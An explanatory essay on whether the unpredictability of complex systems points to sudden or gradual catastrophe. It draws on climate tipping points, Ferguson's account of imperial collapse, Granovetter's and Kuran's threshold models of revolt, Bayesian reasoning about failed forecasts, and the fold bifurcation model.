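# Does the unpredictability of complex systems point to sudden or gradual catastrophe?

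## What counts as abrupt, gradual and unpredictable

Ecosystems, economies and states are complex systems. They consist of many interacting parts, and nobody can work out how the whole will behave by studying each part alone. Such systems are hard to predict, and they sometimes collapse. Some writers infer from this that people should expect catastrophes in complex systems, including any that affects all of humanity, to be sudden. Others expect a long decline in which damage builds up over decades. The dispute draws on ecology, climate science, the study of networks, history and the young field of global catastrophic risk.

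Whether a catastrophe is sudden or gradual matters in practice because a slow decline leaves time to notice the trouble, find out what helps and correct course, while a sudden one requires food stores and emergency plans to be in place beforehand. *Abrupt Impacts of Climate Change* (2013), from the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, lists speed beside magnitude as a fundamental concern because faster change leaves less time to adapt. Change that outpaces plans and budgets also forces people to react when they might have acted ahead. The Council's earlier report, *Abrupt Climate Change* (2002), makes the economic point that much of a country's stock of buildings and equipment may adjust to gradual climate change without major disruption, whereas rapid change can prevent timely repair or replacement.

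Part of the disagreement comes from using the same words with different meanings. "Abrupt" has at least three, and a collapse can be abrupt in one sense and slow in another.

### Complex systems, feedback and resilience

A system can be complicated without being complex. A jet engine has thousands of parts and few people understand all of it, but engineers can work out what it will do from the parts and the fixed relations between them. Road traffic, by contrast, is complex. Each driver follows a few simple rules, such as braking when the car ahead brakes, yet a jam can form on an open road without an accident, and inspecting the cars one at a time would not reveal it. In an ecosystem or an economy, the parts also adapt to one another, so a relation that held last year may not hold next year.

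Feedback is the effect of a system's state on itself. Negative feedback damps a change. For example, a thermostat switches the heating off when a room warms up. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone stands too near its loudspeaker and a faint hum grows into a squeal. "Positive" is a mathematical label and doesn't mean the effect is good. Most systems of interest contain both, and their stability depends on which is stronger.

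Positive feedback can amplify a change without causing runaway change. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) reassesses the parts of the climate that might pass a threshold. On its account, change is runaway only if each trip round the feedback loop produces a further change at least as large as the one before. If each trip produces half the previous change, one degree of warming adds half a degree, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total settles at two degrees, double the original warming. Most positive feedbacks are limited in this way.

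A complex system with a well-known positive feedback can still decline gradually, as Arctic summer sea ice has. Melting ice uncovers dark water, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice, but the summer ice has shrunk roughly in proportion to cumulative emissions. Armstrong McKay and colleagues judge it unlikely that there is a threshold past which the loss would continue if warming stopped.

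Resilience is the size of the disturbance that a system can absorb while keeping its function and structure. A household with six months' savings can lose a wage and carry on much as before, but a household that looks the same from outside and has no savings may lose its home.

Researchers usually draw this as a ball in a valley. The ball is the system's current state, and the valley is one of the fundamental ways in which the system can function, according to Regime Shifts' *What is a regime shift*. The deeper and wider the valley, the more resilient the system. The ridge at the valley's edge is the threshold. After a small disturbance the ball rolls back to the bottom, but once it crosses the ridge it does not return. The valley can also change shape. Hughes and colleagues (2013) describe networks of slow and fast processes that erode an ecosystem's resilience and leave it more vulnerable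 to shocks. In the picture, the valley gets shallower while the ball sits at the bottom, apparently undisturbed.

The 2002 report of the National Research Council describes a ball on a seesaw whose track has a cup at each end. If the far arm is pressed lightly, the ball rocks and settles where it was; if it is pressed harder, the ball rolls into the other cup and stays there after the pressure stops. The device is very simple, yet it changes state abruptly. The committee then asks the reader to imagine the same seesaw shut in a box in a dark room, known only from scratched recordings of its noises. Its behaviour is now very hard to predict, although the seesaw itself has not changed. A system can therefore change abruptly without being complex, and unpredictability can come from the observer's poor view as much as from the system itself.

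### Three senses of "abrupt"

In its plainest sense, "abrupt" means fast in calendar time. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' body for climate science, has defined an abrupt climate change as one that takes a few decades or less and lasts for at least a few decades. Elsewhere, as Armstrong McKay and colleagues point out, the IPCC requires only that the change be substantially faster than in recent history. The warming that ended the Younger Dryas, a cold interval, about 11,500 years ago meets both definitions. In central Greenland, most of that warming took about ten years.

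A second sense compares the change with its cause. In the technical definition that the National Research Council adopted in 2002, an abrupt climate change happens when the climate crosses a threshold and moves to a new state at a rate set by the climate system itself and faster than the cause. A shelf that holds every book added to it for years, then falls when one more is added, changes abruptly in this sense. Used without qualification, "abrupt change" is best kept for this meaning, and "gradual change" for change that keeps pace with its cause, because the comparison reveals something about how the system works. Speed alone may show only that the cause changed quickly, and climate models sometimes produce sudden shifts just because the forcing jumped and the model followed, with no threshold involved.

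For policy purposes, the 2002 report also defines a change as abrupt if it comes so rapidly and unexpectedly that people or ecosystems have difficulty adapting. The National Research Council committee of 2013 went further and called abruptness relative to expectations, which people mostly form by extending recent history in a straight line. Its example is an air-conditioning system that engineers size for today's climate and expect to run for thirty years. Warming over several decades can make the system useless well before then, even though such warming hardly seems abrupt.

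The Greenland ice sheet shows how much these senses can differ. As the ice melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster, and beyond some level of warming the loss sustains itself. Armstrong McKay and colleagues put that level at about 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures, with a range of 0.8 to 3°C, and estimate that the collapse would take around 10,000 years, with a range of 1,000 to 15,000. The collapse would therefore be much slower than its cause, since humanity's emissions change over decades, and they state that their definition of a tipping point includes such changes. Some scientists prefer a definition that requires rapid change, but Armstrong McKay told a journalist for Carbon Brief's *Global warming above 1.5C could trigger ‘multiple’ tipping points* that this would exclude Greenland. *Status of Earth system tipping points*, a newer assessment by Armstrong McKay,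 Buxton and colleagues (2025), widens the threshold range to 0.8–3.4°C and still estimates that the melting would take millennia.

Other definitions of a tipping point are similarly loose about speed. The review *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) treats abruptness and irreversibility as additions often made to the definition, and *Global Tipping Points* (2023), an assessment by more than 120 scientists, explicitly allows for tipping points that are neither abrupt nor irreversible. Knowing that a system has a tipping point is therefore little guide to how quickly it would change.

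One event can also have a fast part and a slow part. ICCI's *Past Antarctic Ice Sheet Tipping Points Occurred Within a Single Decade* summarises research on eight periods at the end of the last ice age when Antarctica shed great masses of icebergs. In most of them, the ice sheet reached a critical point of destabilisation within ten years, then kept losing ice for centuries or millennia. Whether such an event counts as sudden depends on whether we measure the time taken to reach the critical point or the time taken to lose the ice. A slow collapse can have faster consequences elsewhere. *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements* (2025) discusses a simple model in which meltwater from a tipping Greenland ice sheet can shut down the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. The ocean's response depends on how the melting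 unfolds, and the melting is the slower of the two processes.

Gradual change can also come as a surprise. Springtime ozone over Antarctica began to decline slowly in the late 1960s, but scientists reported the decline only in 1985, more than fifteen years later, when nearly half of the ozone had gone. Satellites had missed it because of gaps in the record and because analysts had rejected readings that looked anomalous. However, the National Research Council counts the ozone hole as an abrupt change, because the hole opened within a few years once chlorine crossed a threshold, exceeding nitrogen oxides in the lower polar stratosphere.

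"Unpredictable" can mean that a forecaster does not know whether a system will collapse, when it will collapse, or how fast. For Greenland, the threshold is uncertain by more than two and a half degrees, so nobody can name the decade in which warming will cross it, if it has not already done so. Yet the estimates agree that the melting would take at least a thousand years. In more severe cases, which risk analysts call deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. Forecasts about whole societies often involve deep uncertainty.

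### Grades of catastrophe

Societal collapse is a large loss of a society's political organisation, its population, or both. Which of these a historian measures matters, because a state can break up while most of its former subjects go on farming. Collapse in this sense may be confined to one region, and other states may later form there.

Definitions of global catastrophe commonly require either that a sizeable share of humanity die or that well-being fall steeply across the world, according to *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, a literature survey by Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025). Many writers set the share at a tenth, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. No event in recent history meets that threshold. Jehn and colleagues call COVID-19 one of the closest, and it killed well under one per cent of humanity.

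An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The survey's examples of the latter are a global collapse that never ends and a long-lasting global dictatorship. Permanence distinguishes this grade more than the number of dead. A plague that killed half of humanity but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe, not an existential one. An endless worldwide tyranny might count as existential even if it killed comparatively few people. The grade is therefore hard to assign while events are under way, because the first decades of a global collapse could look the same whether or not humanity would later recover. Recovery is uncertain, partly because earlier generations have already burned most of the easily reached fossil fuels.

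None of these definitions includes a time limit, so it would count as extinction whether humanity died out in a year or dwindled away over several centuries.

### Three time profiles

Collapses of any grade can follow different courses, and three of these cover most of what people mean when they argue about how fast collapse happens.

A healthy system can fail suddenly when an overwhelming shock pushes it out of a very stable state, as a large asteroid would if it struck a prosperous world. The system's condition beforehand would give no warning, although astronomers might detect the asteroid.

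In slow erosion followed by sudden failure, the valley becomes shallower for years until a modest push is enough to move the system out of it. The household that spends its savings and then loses a wage follows this course. An observer who watches only income and spending will see nothing wrong until the end, and may well blame the whole failure on the lost wage. Much of the argument about existential risk depends on the difference between these two courses. The "decisive" hypothesis is built on one overwhelming event, and the "accumulative" hypothesis on smaller harms that wear resilience away.

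When decline is gradual to the end, the ball stays in its valley and moves as the valley floor moves. Arctic summer sea ice has behaved this way so far, in that less warming would have meant less loss at every stage. Gradual decline leaves time to correct it, though people may not use that time.

The Greenland ice sheet fits none of the three categories neatly. Its collapse would lag far behind the warming that caused it, and would at some point continue without further warming. The delay could leave time to reverse the warming. According to Global Tipping Points' *Ice sheets* (2023), an ice sheet might withstand temperatures above its threshold for decades or even centuries, so warming could in theory pass 1.5°C and return below it by 2100 without setting off the collapse. The assessment calls these grace periods very uncertain. Once a grace period ended, it would be too late to save the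 ice, but the melting would take millennia, which would leave time to move ports and cities.

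## Does unpredictability make sudden collapse more likely?

In *Complexity and Collapse* (2010), an essay in Foreign Affairs, the historian Niall Ferguson made the case for expecting sudden collapse. He argued that if empires are complex systems, the old view that they rise, mature and decay over centuries leads people to overestimate how much time they have.

### Ferguson's argument

Ferguson's first premise is that great powers are complex systems. Even an emperor's power depends on economic, social and political relations that no one person controls. The second is that complex systems seem stable for an unpredictable length of time, until a small trigger sets off a crisis, as one grain of sand can bring down a pile. He concludes that great powers fall abruptly and that debating the stages of their decline may be a waste of time. His examples are western Rome, Ming China, Bourbon France,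 the dynastic empires that broke up after the First World War, the British Empire and the Soviet Union.

He also describes how such a fall might begin. He argues that a government's solvency depends less on the size of its debt than on the interest rate investors demand. If investors start to doubt that the government will pay, they demand a higher rate, which increases the deficit and makes their doubt look justified. Greece had just gone through this at the end of 2009.

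Few people would dispute the first premise. The conclusion depends on the second, which makes two separate claims: that nobody can know how long the stability will last, and that the failure will be abrupt. The conclusion would still follow without the claim about timing, which implies nothing about how fast a system fails. So the unpredictability adds nothing to the argument for suddenness, because Ferguson has already assumed that the failure is abrupt.

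The assumption is too strong as a general rule. Arctic summer sea ice, for example, has shrunk in step with emissions despite its positive feedback. In Commentary's *Rome and the Romanovs We Are Not*, a critic unconvinced by Ferguson restates his thesis as the more modest claim that empires *can* collapse suddenly without a long decline. A few examples are enough to support that. But Ferguson concludes that empires, like all complex adaptive systems, collapse abruptly, and to support that he would also have to count the empires that shrank slowly.

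Some of his supporting material is about size rather than speed. He points out that forest fires have no typical size, and that a fire twice as large as last year's is roughly four to eight times less likely. This makes the damage from the next fire hard to predict, but a very large fire may burn for months.

Other critics object that Ferguson underrates slow causes. He dismisses most long-run explanations as what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the narrative fallacy, the habit of building a satisfying story once the outcome is known. He complains that historians trace the First World War to a treaty of 1839 when diplomatic blunders in the summer of 1914 are enough to explain it. His warning about hindsight is fair. But a critic writing for History News Network notes that Edward Gibbon, the eighteenth-century historian of Rome's fall, later regretted not tracing the decline to the civil wars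 after Nero, some four centuries before the western empire ended.

Ferguson's own cases also contain slow causes. He blames the fall of the French monarchy partly on the cost of a war it had joined in the 1770s. His warning to the United States rests on a public debt that forecasters expected to grow from $5.8 trillion in 2008 to $14.3 trillion in 2019, and he gave the lecture version of the essay, *Empires on the Edge of Chaos* (2010), the subtitle "The Nasty Fiscal Arithmetic of Imperial Decline". Debts that large take years to build up. The sandpile works the same way, since a single grain starts an avalanche only because thousands of earlier grains have steepened the slope. When a tiny trigger brings down something large, that is usually a reason to look for slow erosion before the sudden failure. A government that hopes to prevent the fall can therefore measure its debts and reduce them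 while it still looks stable.

### Why forecasts fail

Forecasts of complex systems fail for several different reasons, and most of them have no bearing on how fast a collapse would be.

One reason is sensitivity to initial conditions, an idea associated with the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. In the early 1960s he restarted a computer simulation of the weather from rounded numbers, and the simulated weather soon bore no resemblance to the original run. His model contained no element of chance, but the small rounding errors roughly doubled again and again. If an error doubles every two days, measurements ten times as accurate would extend the forecast by less than a week, because an error grows tenfold in only a little over three doublings.

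A system can be unpredictable in this way and never collapse. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London three weeks from today, but the temperature will certainly not be 60°C. Ferguson borrows the popular image of a butterfly in the Amazon whose wingbeat causes a hurricane in England. The wingbeat may change which storms form and when, but it is as likely to prevent a given hurricane as to cause it, and it doesn't make the atmosphere more prone to hurricanes.

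Forecasters may also not know a system's structure or the values of its parameters. That made the seesaw shut in a dark room hard to predict, and it is part of why Greenland's ice sheet is hard to predict. The seesaw tips in a moment and the ice would take millennia to melt, so this ignorance can't determine how fast a system changes.

Random shocks are a third reason. On an imaginary island with ten sacks of grain in reserve, a coin toss each year decides whether the islanders add a sack or lose one. Mathematicians call this a random walk. The store is certain to run out eventually, but no one can predict when. Among many such islands, about a tenth would run out within 36 years and half within about 220, while another tenth would still have grain after 6,000 years. Yet the store never changes by more than one sack a year, so an islander who counts five sacks knows that at least five years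 remain. If the danger were instead a rare fire that burned the whole store, the date would be just as hard to predict, but the collapse would take one night. The speed of collapse depends on the size of the shocks compared with the reserve.

The last reason is that people react to forecasts, which does have some connection with speed. Reactions can damp a change. If a radio station forecasts a jam on one road, drivers take another and the jam may never form. Reactions can also amplify a change, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads its depositors to withdraw their money. If everyone knew that a currency would lose a third of its value on Friday, they would sell on Thursday, and anyone who foresaw that would sell on Wednesday. A decline that people could see coming becomes a sudden rush that nobody can date in advance. Ferguson's account of government debt relies on this kind of amplification,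 and it is the most persuasive part of his essay. But reactions that damp a change make forecasts fail just as surely, and they prevent the crash.

Speed and predictability can therefore vary separately, and it is easy to find examples of all four combinations.

| | Abrupt | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable** | A slender column under a slowly growing weight buckles at a load that engineers can calculate | The number of retirees per worker rises as people who are already alive grow old |
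| **Unpredictable** | The Iranian revolution of 1978–79 swept away a monarchy that foreign governments thought secure | The island's grain store drifts up and down until it is empty, at an unknown date |

### A riot that depends on one person

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a simple case in which a tiny difference determines whether almost nothing happens or a mass riot breaks out. In his model, each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person will join. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone, while someone with a threshold of 99 will join only when 99 others have.

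In Granovetter's example, 100 people in a square have the thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Two rioters then bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the window still breaks, but everybody else is waiting to see at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one. He remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

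The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r, that is, when everyone whose threshold has been reached is already rioting.

Granovetter applied the rule to crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds are tightly bunched, hardly anyone is willing to go first. As he increased the spread, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 12.2. Even someone who knew the crowd's average threshold exactly could not tell from it whether to expect about six rioters or nearly 100.

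Knowing the distribution of thresholds across the whole city would not be enough to predict a riot either. Granovetter calculated that if thresholds are spread evenly through the population and crowds of 100 gather at random, 37 per cent of the crowds will contain nobody willing to start a riot. Another 14 per cent will contain a single instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half of the crowds will produce at most one rioter, while others from the same city may produce a large riot.

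The model determines how large the riot grows but not how fast, because it counts time in steps that can be any length. In the crowd of 100, people join one at a time, so if each takes a minute to react, everyone is rioting within 100 minutes. Granovetter also had in mind migration and the spread of birth control among village women, where people might watch their neighbours for a year before deciding. At one step a year, the same cascade would take a century, and its final size would be no easier to predict.

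Crowd behaviour can also become more predictable and still end in mass participation. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated Granovetter's bell-curve crowds at the critical spread. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the crowds ended with nearly everyone taking part, and the rest stalled. The researchers then let people occasionally join too early or hold back too long, with an average error rate of 3 per cent. Crowds of 100 now converged on full participation, and hardly differed from one another after about 25 steps, because the errors carried the cascades across the gaps where they had previously stopped.

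The randomness didn't always make riots easier to predict. Crowds of ten remained unpredictable, and in crowds with too few instigators, where exact thresholds would reliably have produced no riot, an erratic person sometimes started one. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that this "spontaneous instigation" may help explain revolutionary surprises such as the collapse of the Soviet Union. Their explanation is a conjecture from simulations, and Granovetter's original article didn't test the model on real events either.

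### Why the revolutions of 1989 were a surprise

In a dictatorship, people have good reason to hide their thresholds. The economist Timur Kuran built a theory of revolution on this observation in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). People who come to dislike their government tend to hide their dislike as long as the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. Each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public against the discomfort of expressing views they do not hold. The rewards and punishments depend on how many others take that side. When the opposition seems to be growing, those who most want change speak out first. Their example makes speaking out less risky for the next group, and so on down to people who were only mildly discontented.

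In two of Kuran's worked examples, public support for the opposition is zero. In one, a protest movement fades away unless people come to expect that more than half of the population, weighted by influence, will back it; past that point, support grows to 80 per cent. In the other, expected support of just over 20 per cent is enough, and actual support then grows to 100 per cent. An observer who counted only public opponents might judge the two regimes equally safe.

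Discontent can therefore build up for years without any sign. This settles much of the disagreement between Ferguson and the historians he criticises. Kuran quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought that the French Revolution took the world by surprise yet was the inevitable result of a long gestation. Both can be true, or nearly so, if slow causes were changing private opinions while public behaviour stayed the same.

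There is strong historical evidence that well-placed people fail to see revolutions coming. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, leading the movement against the Shah from exile, told close associates that the Shah would suppress the unrest. In early 1917, weeks before the Tsar fell, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would die before the revolution came.

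Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, extended the theory to the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989. East Europeans had hidden their dislike of these governments, which misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. Opposition was ready to grow explosively once enough people lost their fear of showing what they thought. On this account, the collapse was sudden because so many people were already close to switching sides, and it came as a surprise because nobody could count those people beforehand. Unpredictability and speed go together in this case because the hidden thresholds caused both.

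Some scholars dispute this account of 1989. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp argues from surveys taken in 1990 that East German protesters overestimated their chance of changing the regime, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the population thought its rulers invincible. But the respondents answered after the regime had given way, and may have remembered more confidence than they had felt. The historian Stephen Kotkin gives the main role to the communist establishment and compares East Germany to a Ponzi scheme that ended in a bank run. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thinks this argument spoils Kotkin's book. Still, a Ponzi scheme also has a hidden weakness that builds up slowly and comes to light all at once, so Kotkin's account is similar to Kuran's on this point.

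Kuran limits his theory by setting aside social conflicts that show themselves gradually and take a long time to resolve, much as a medical researcher might study only apparently healthy people who die suddenly of heart attacks. Such a study can explain sudden deaths without showing what share of all deaths are sudden. Hidden preferences also do not always produce a revolution in his model. In one of his examples, a large shift in the incentives to speak out raises public support for the opposition only from zero to 5 per cent. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), which tests the theory by computer simulation, treats revolutionary cascades as possible but rare.

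### How much a failed forecast tells us

It is safer to infer that a sudden collapse will be hard to predict than to infer from unpredictability that a collapse will be sudden. Forecasters often extend past trends, so they tend to miss abrupt changes, which break those trends. But they miss many gradual changes too, so a failed forecast is only weak evidence that a system changes abruptly.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how weak. Suppose we are unsure whether a system is of a type that collapses abruptly or a type that declines gradually, and we learn that forecasts of it have failed. Then

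odds of abrupt after = odds of abrupt before × (failure rate for abrupt types ÷ failure rate for gradual types).

Suppose, using numbers made up for illustration, that forecasts fail for 90 per cent of systems that collapse abruptly and 60 per cent of those that decline gradually. Given 100 systems of each type, forecasts would fail for 150, of which 90, or 60 per cent, are abrupt. A failed forecast would therefore raise the probability that a system is abrupt from 50 per cent to 60. Someone who began by thinking gradual decline four times as likely would move from 20 per cent to about 27 and should still expect gradual decline.

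Only the ratio of the two failure rates matters. If forecasts failed for 99 per cent of both types, a failure would be no evidence of which type we had. This is a problem for the argument from complexity, because the more strongly its supporters claim that all complex systems defy prediction, the closer to one their claim puts the ratio, and the less we can learn from any particular failure.

Better evidence could change the ratio considerably. If forecasts failed for only 10 per cent of gradual-type systems, even odds would become 9 to 1. To find out, researchers would need a set of systems chosen without regard to how each one ended, forecasts made in advance, and a measure of how fast each system changed compared with the pressure on it. A list of famous surprises wouldn't be enough, because it leaves out the collapses that people foresaw and the slow declines that nobody found memorable.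 The reasoning would also be circular if historians call a fall sudden partly because it astonished people at the time, since sudden falls would then be unpredictable by definition.

It also matters what the forecasters got wrong. Someone who misjudges when the island's grain will run out may still be right about how slowly it can run out. Ten failed forecasts are not ten separate pieces of evidence if they all relied on the same mistaken assumption.

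The reason a forecast failed is better evidence about sudden collapse than the fact that it failed. If it failed because small measurement errors grew, the odds of sudden collapse stay roughly the same. There is much better reason to expect a sudden collapse if the forecast failed because frightened citizens lied to pollsters while waiting to see what their neighbours would do. But most of the evidence in that case is the citizens' fear and their watching of one another, which an investigator could look for before any forecast had failed.

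## Tipping points and the speed of collapse

A known tipping point is much better evidence than a failed forecast that a system may collapse suddenly, because once the system passes the threshold, its own feedbacks carry it to a different state. But some systems with tipping points take millennia to change, and others lose one part at a time. Ecologists also disagree about how often real ecosystems have detectable thresholds.

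### The fold model

The standard model of a tipping point is a single equation:

dx/dt = m + x − x³.

Here x is the state of the system, for example the stock of fish in a bay, measured relative to an intermediate level, so a negative x means a poor stock. The number m represents outside conditions and falls as fishing gets heavier. The rate at which x changes is dx/dt. On the right, the term x is a positive feedback, which pushes a good stock up and a poor one down. The term −x³ is a negative feedback, weak near the middle and strong at the extremes, which keeps x from rising or falling without limit.

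The system rests where dx/dt is zero, which happens at x = 1, 0 and −1 when m is 0. The states 1 and −1 are stable, like the floors of two valleys, and 0 is the ridge between them. The stock recovers to 1 if it starts just above the ridge and sinks to −1 if it starts just below it.

As m falls, the upper valley floor and the ridge move towards each other:

| m | Upper stable state | Ridge | Smallest push that tips the system |
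|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| −0.385 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0 |

By the time m reaches −0.3, the state has fallen by about a fifth, but the disturbance needed to tip it has shrunk by more than half, so counting fish alone would underestimate the danger.

The resting states satisfy m = x³ − x, and this curve turns back on itself where 3x² − 1 = 0, which gives x = 0.577 and m = −0.385. At that point the upper state and the ridge meet and vanish in a fold bifurcation. The only resting state left is at x = −1.155, and x drops to it, so most of the damage comes after the last small worsening of conditions.

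Restoring the old conditions does not bring the fish back, an effect called hysteresis. When m returns to 0, where x was once 1, the system stays in the lower valley, at −1. The lower state vanishes and x jumps to 1.155 only when m rises to +0.385. *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems* gives the cod of the Northwest Atlantic as a likely example. The stock collapsed in the 1990s and showed few signs of recovery after roughly three decades of fishing restrictions. Shallow lakes that have turned from clear to murky are also hard to turn back.

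A system without the positive feedback behaves quite differently. In the equation

dx/dt = m − x

there is one resting state, x = m. If m falls slowly from 0 to −0.385, x falls by the same amount, a little behind, and if m recovers, x returns by the way it came. There is no level of pressure at which a small extra amount does unusual harm.

Anyone who knows the first equation can calculate its threshold to any precision, but in practice people rarely know the equation. Two fisheries, one following each rule, could both decline mildly for years, and people might not be able to tell from the catch records alone which fishery followed which rule.

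### Three routes over the edge

*Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) describes three ways a system can leave its valley. The pressure can cross a threshold, a random shock can throw the system over the ridge, or the pressure can change too fast for the system to keep up. The date of collapse is hard to predict in each case, but for a different reason.

In the fold model, the system collapses by crossing a threshold, and this is the route by which a slow pressure causes a fast collapse. The date of the crossing is predictable in principle. If m starts at 0 and falls by 0.01 a year, it reaches the fold after about 38.5 years. If researchers know only that the threshold lies between −0.3 and −0.5, the crossing could come at any time between year 30 and year 50. Better measurements would narrow that range.

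Even when the threshold is well known, random shocks prevent forecasters from predicting the year in which a system will tip, though they can still estimate the yearly risk. At m = −0.3, any shock larger than 0.45 will tip the system even though the pressure hasn't reached the fold. If such a shock has a 2 per cent chance of arriving in any year, the average wait is 50 years, but there is about one chance in ten that the system will tip within five years and another one in ten that it will survive for more than 114. If the pressure keeps growing, smaller shocks can tip the system, and the yearly risk rises because small shocks are usually more common than large ones.

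The third route is less intuitive, because a system can tip without its valley getting any shallower. A standard illustration is

dx/dt = (x + rt)² − 1,

where t is time and r is the speed at which conditions change. At any moment there is a stable state at −1 − rt and a ridge at 1 − rt. They are always two units apart, but both drift downwards at speed r. The system can move down at a speed of at most 1, because the square is never negative. If r is less than 1, x follows the valley floor at a short distance. If r is greater than 1, x falls further and further behind until the ridge overtakes it, and then it runs away upwards. The same total change in conditions, spread over a longer period, would have done no harm.

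Living things may face this danger when they need time to adapt. Chaparro-Pedraza (2021) modelled evolving populations in *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems* and found that rapid environmental change could tip an ecosystem before the stress reached its tipping point. Populations with a lot of inherited variation evolved faster and were less vulnerable. There is no single safe level of pressure for this kind of tipping, and a forecaster has to know how fast people will increase the pressure. Even that may not be enough near the critical speed. Lohmann points out that in chaotic systems, two simulations that start almost identically and face almost the same pressure can differ in whether they tip.

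The routes often combine. Years of drying can bring a forest close to its threshold and an ordinary fire can then finish it.

### Why tipping can be slow

A unit of time in the fold model, like a step in Granovetter's model, could be an hour or a century, so a bacterial culture and an ice sheet could follow the same curve.

The fall can also be slow relative to the system's own response time. Suppose x starts at 1, and m drops at once to a value just past the fold and stays there. If m goes past the fold by 0.1, x takes about 7 units of time to fall to −1. If m goes past by 0.01, x takes about 23 units, and if by only 0.0001, about 240. The delay arises because x moves extremely slowly through the place where the valley floor used to be. For most of those 240 units, an observer would see little change and might conclude that the system was safe, although it was already certain to collapse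 if m stayed at its new value.

This delay allows time for rescue. With m held 0.1 past the fold, x takes about 5.5 time units to sink to 0, which is where the ridge lies when m is 0. If people restore m to 0 before then, x climbs back to 1, but if they act a little later, it continues down to −1. The grace periods that scientists hope for with ice sheets work on the same principle. Lohmann expects such lingering states in the climate too but considers their lifetimes essentially unpredictable, so nobody could count on a particular number of years.

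Spatial structure is another reason for slow collapse. The fold model represents a whole forest or sea as a single number, and *Scaling up our understanding of tipping points* (2023) notes that theorists have concentrated on systems with few species, no spatial structure, or both. In 2021 the ecologist Max Rietkerk and colleagues argued in *Science* that complex systems can avoid tipping by forming patterns. In some drylands, for instance, plants help their close neighbours by letting more rain soak into the soil, but compete for water with plants further away. As rain becomes scarcer, an even cover of plants can break up into stripes or spots. Each patch collects water from the bare ground around it, so some vegetation survives in conditions that would kill an even cover.

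*Vegetation Patterning Can Both Impede and Trigger Critical Transitions* (2025) compares two runs of a savanna model, one that represented space and one that did not. Both started from the same even mixture of trees and grass, and conditions slowly worsened past the tipping point. The run without space lost its trees and became grassland, while in the run with space, stripes of vegetation formed and persisted. As the title indicates, patterns can also trigger a transition. *Rethinking tipping points in spatial ecosystems* (2023) attributes the protective effect to self-organised patterns in drylands, but to existing differences between places in humid savannas.

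Large parts of the climate may also collapse piece by piece. Southern Greenland is closer to melting than the north but receives far more snow. In simulations that Lohmann reviews, the ice sheet has four alternative stable states, including one in which only the south has collapsed and one in which only the north has. He expects Antarctica, which is larger and more varied, to lose its ice in steps as different regions pass their thresholds at different levels of warming.

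The Atlantic overturning circulation might fail in stages as well. The simplest models treat the northern Atlantic as one well-mixed box, which tips as a whole. Lohmann describes a model with two northern boxes, one for the Labrador side and one for the Nordic seas. If one box receives both stronger cooling and more fresh water than the other, the circulation to only one of them stops at an intermediate tipping point. If one box receives stronger cooling and the other receives more fresh water, the model has two partly collapsed states.

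These partial collapses come from models, some of them very simple, and Lohmann acknowledges that they may not appear in better ones. Small-scale turbulence might merge neighbouring states and leave only a few large tipping points, or the extra states might be artefacts of coarse resolution. He also says that as models include more processes, the steps may become so small that the change looks continuous. In that case, a system with many tipping points would decline gradually.

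When a slow collapse triggers a faster one, the faster one can be harder to predict. For example, the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet might trigger a faster collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) study such pairs in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* and find cases where only the first collapse is predictable.

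### How common are thresholds?

Laboratory experiments show that living populations can follow the fold model closely. *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012) describes experiments on baker's yeast fed on ordinary sugar. Yeast breaks this sugar down outside the cell, so each cell benefits from its neighbours' work, and a population grows about 40 per cent faster at medium density than at low density. Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh food and discarded the rest, which amounted to a fixed death rate. With a dilution factor of 750, for example, one part in 750 survived.

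They repeated this at eight dilution factors and with many starting densities. At a factor of 250, the populations always settled at a healthy level. Between 500 and about 1,600, they survived if they started above a critical density and otherwise died out. As the factor rose, the healthy level and the critical density converged, and every population died beyond the point where they met. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* reports a later experiment in which yeast was stable at 1,400 and died out at 1,600, with the tipping point estimated at about 1,505.

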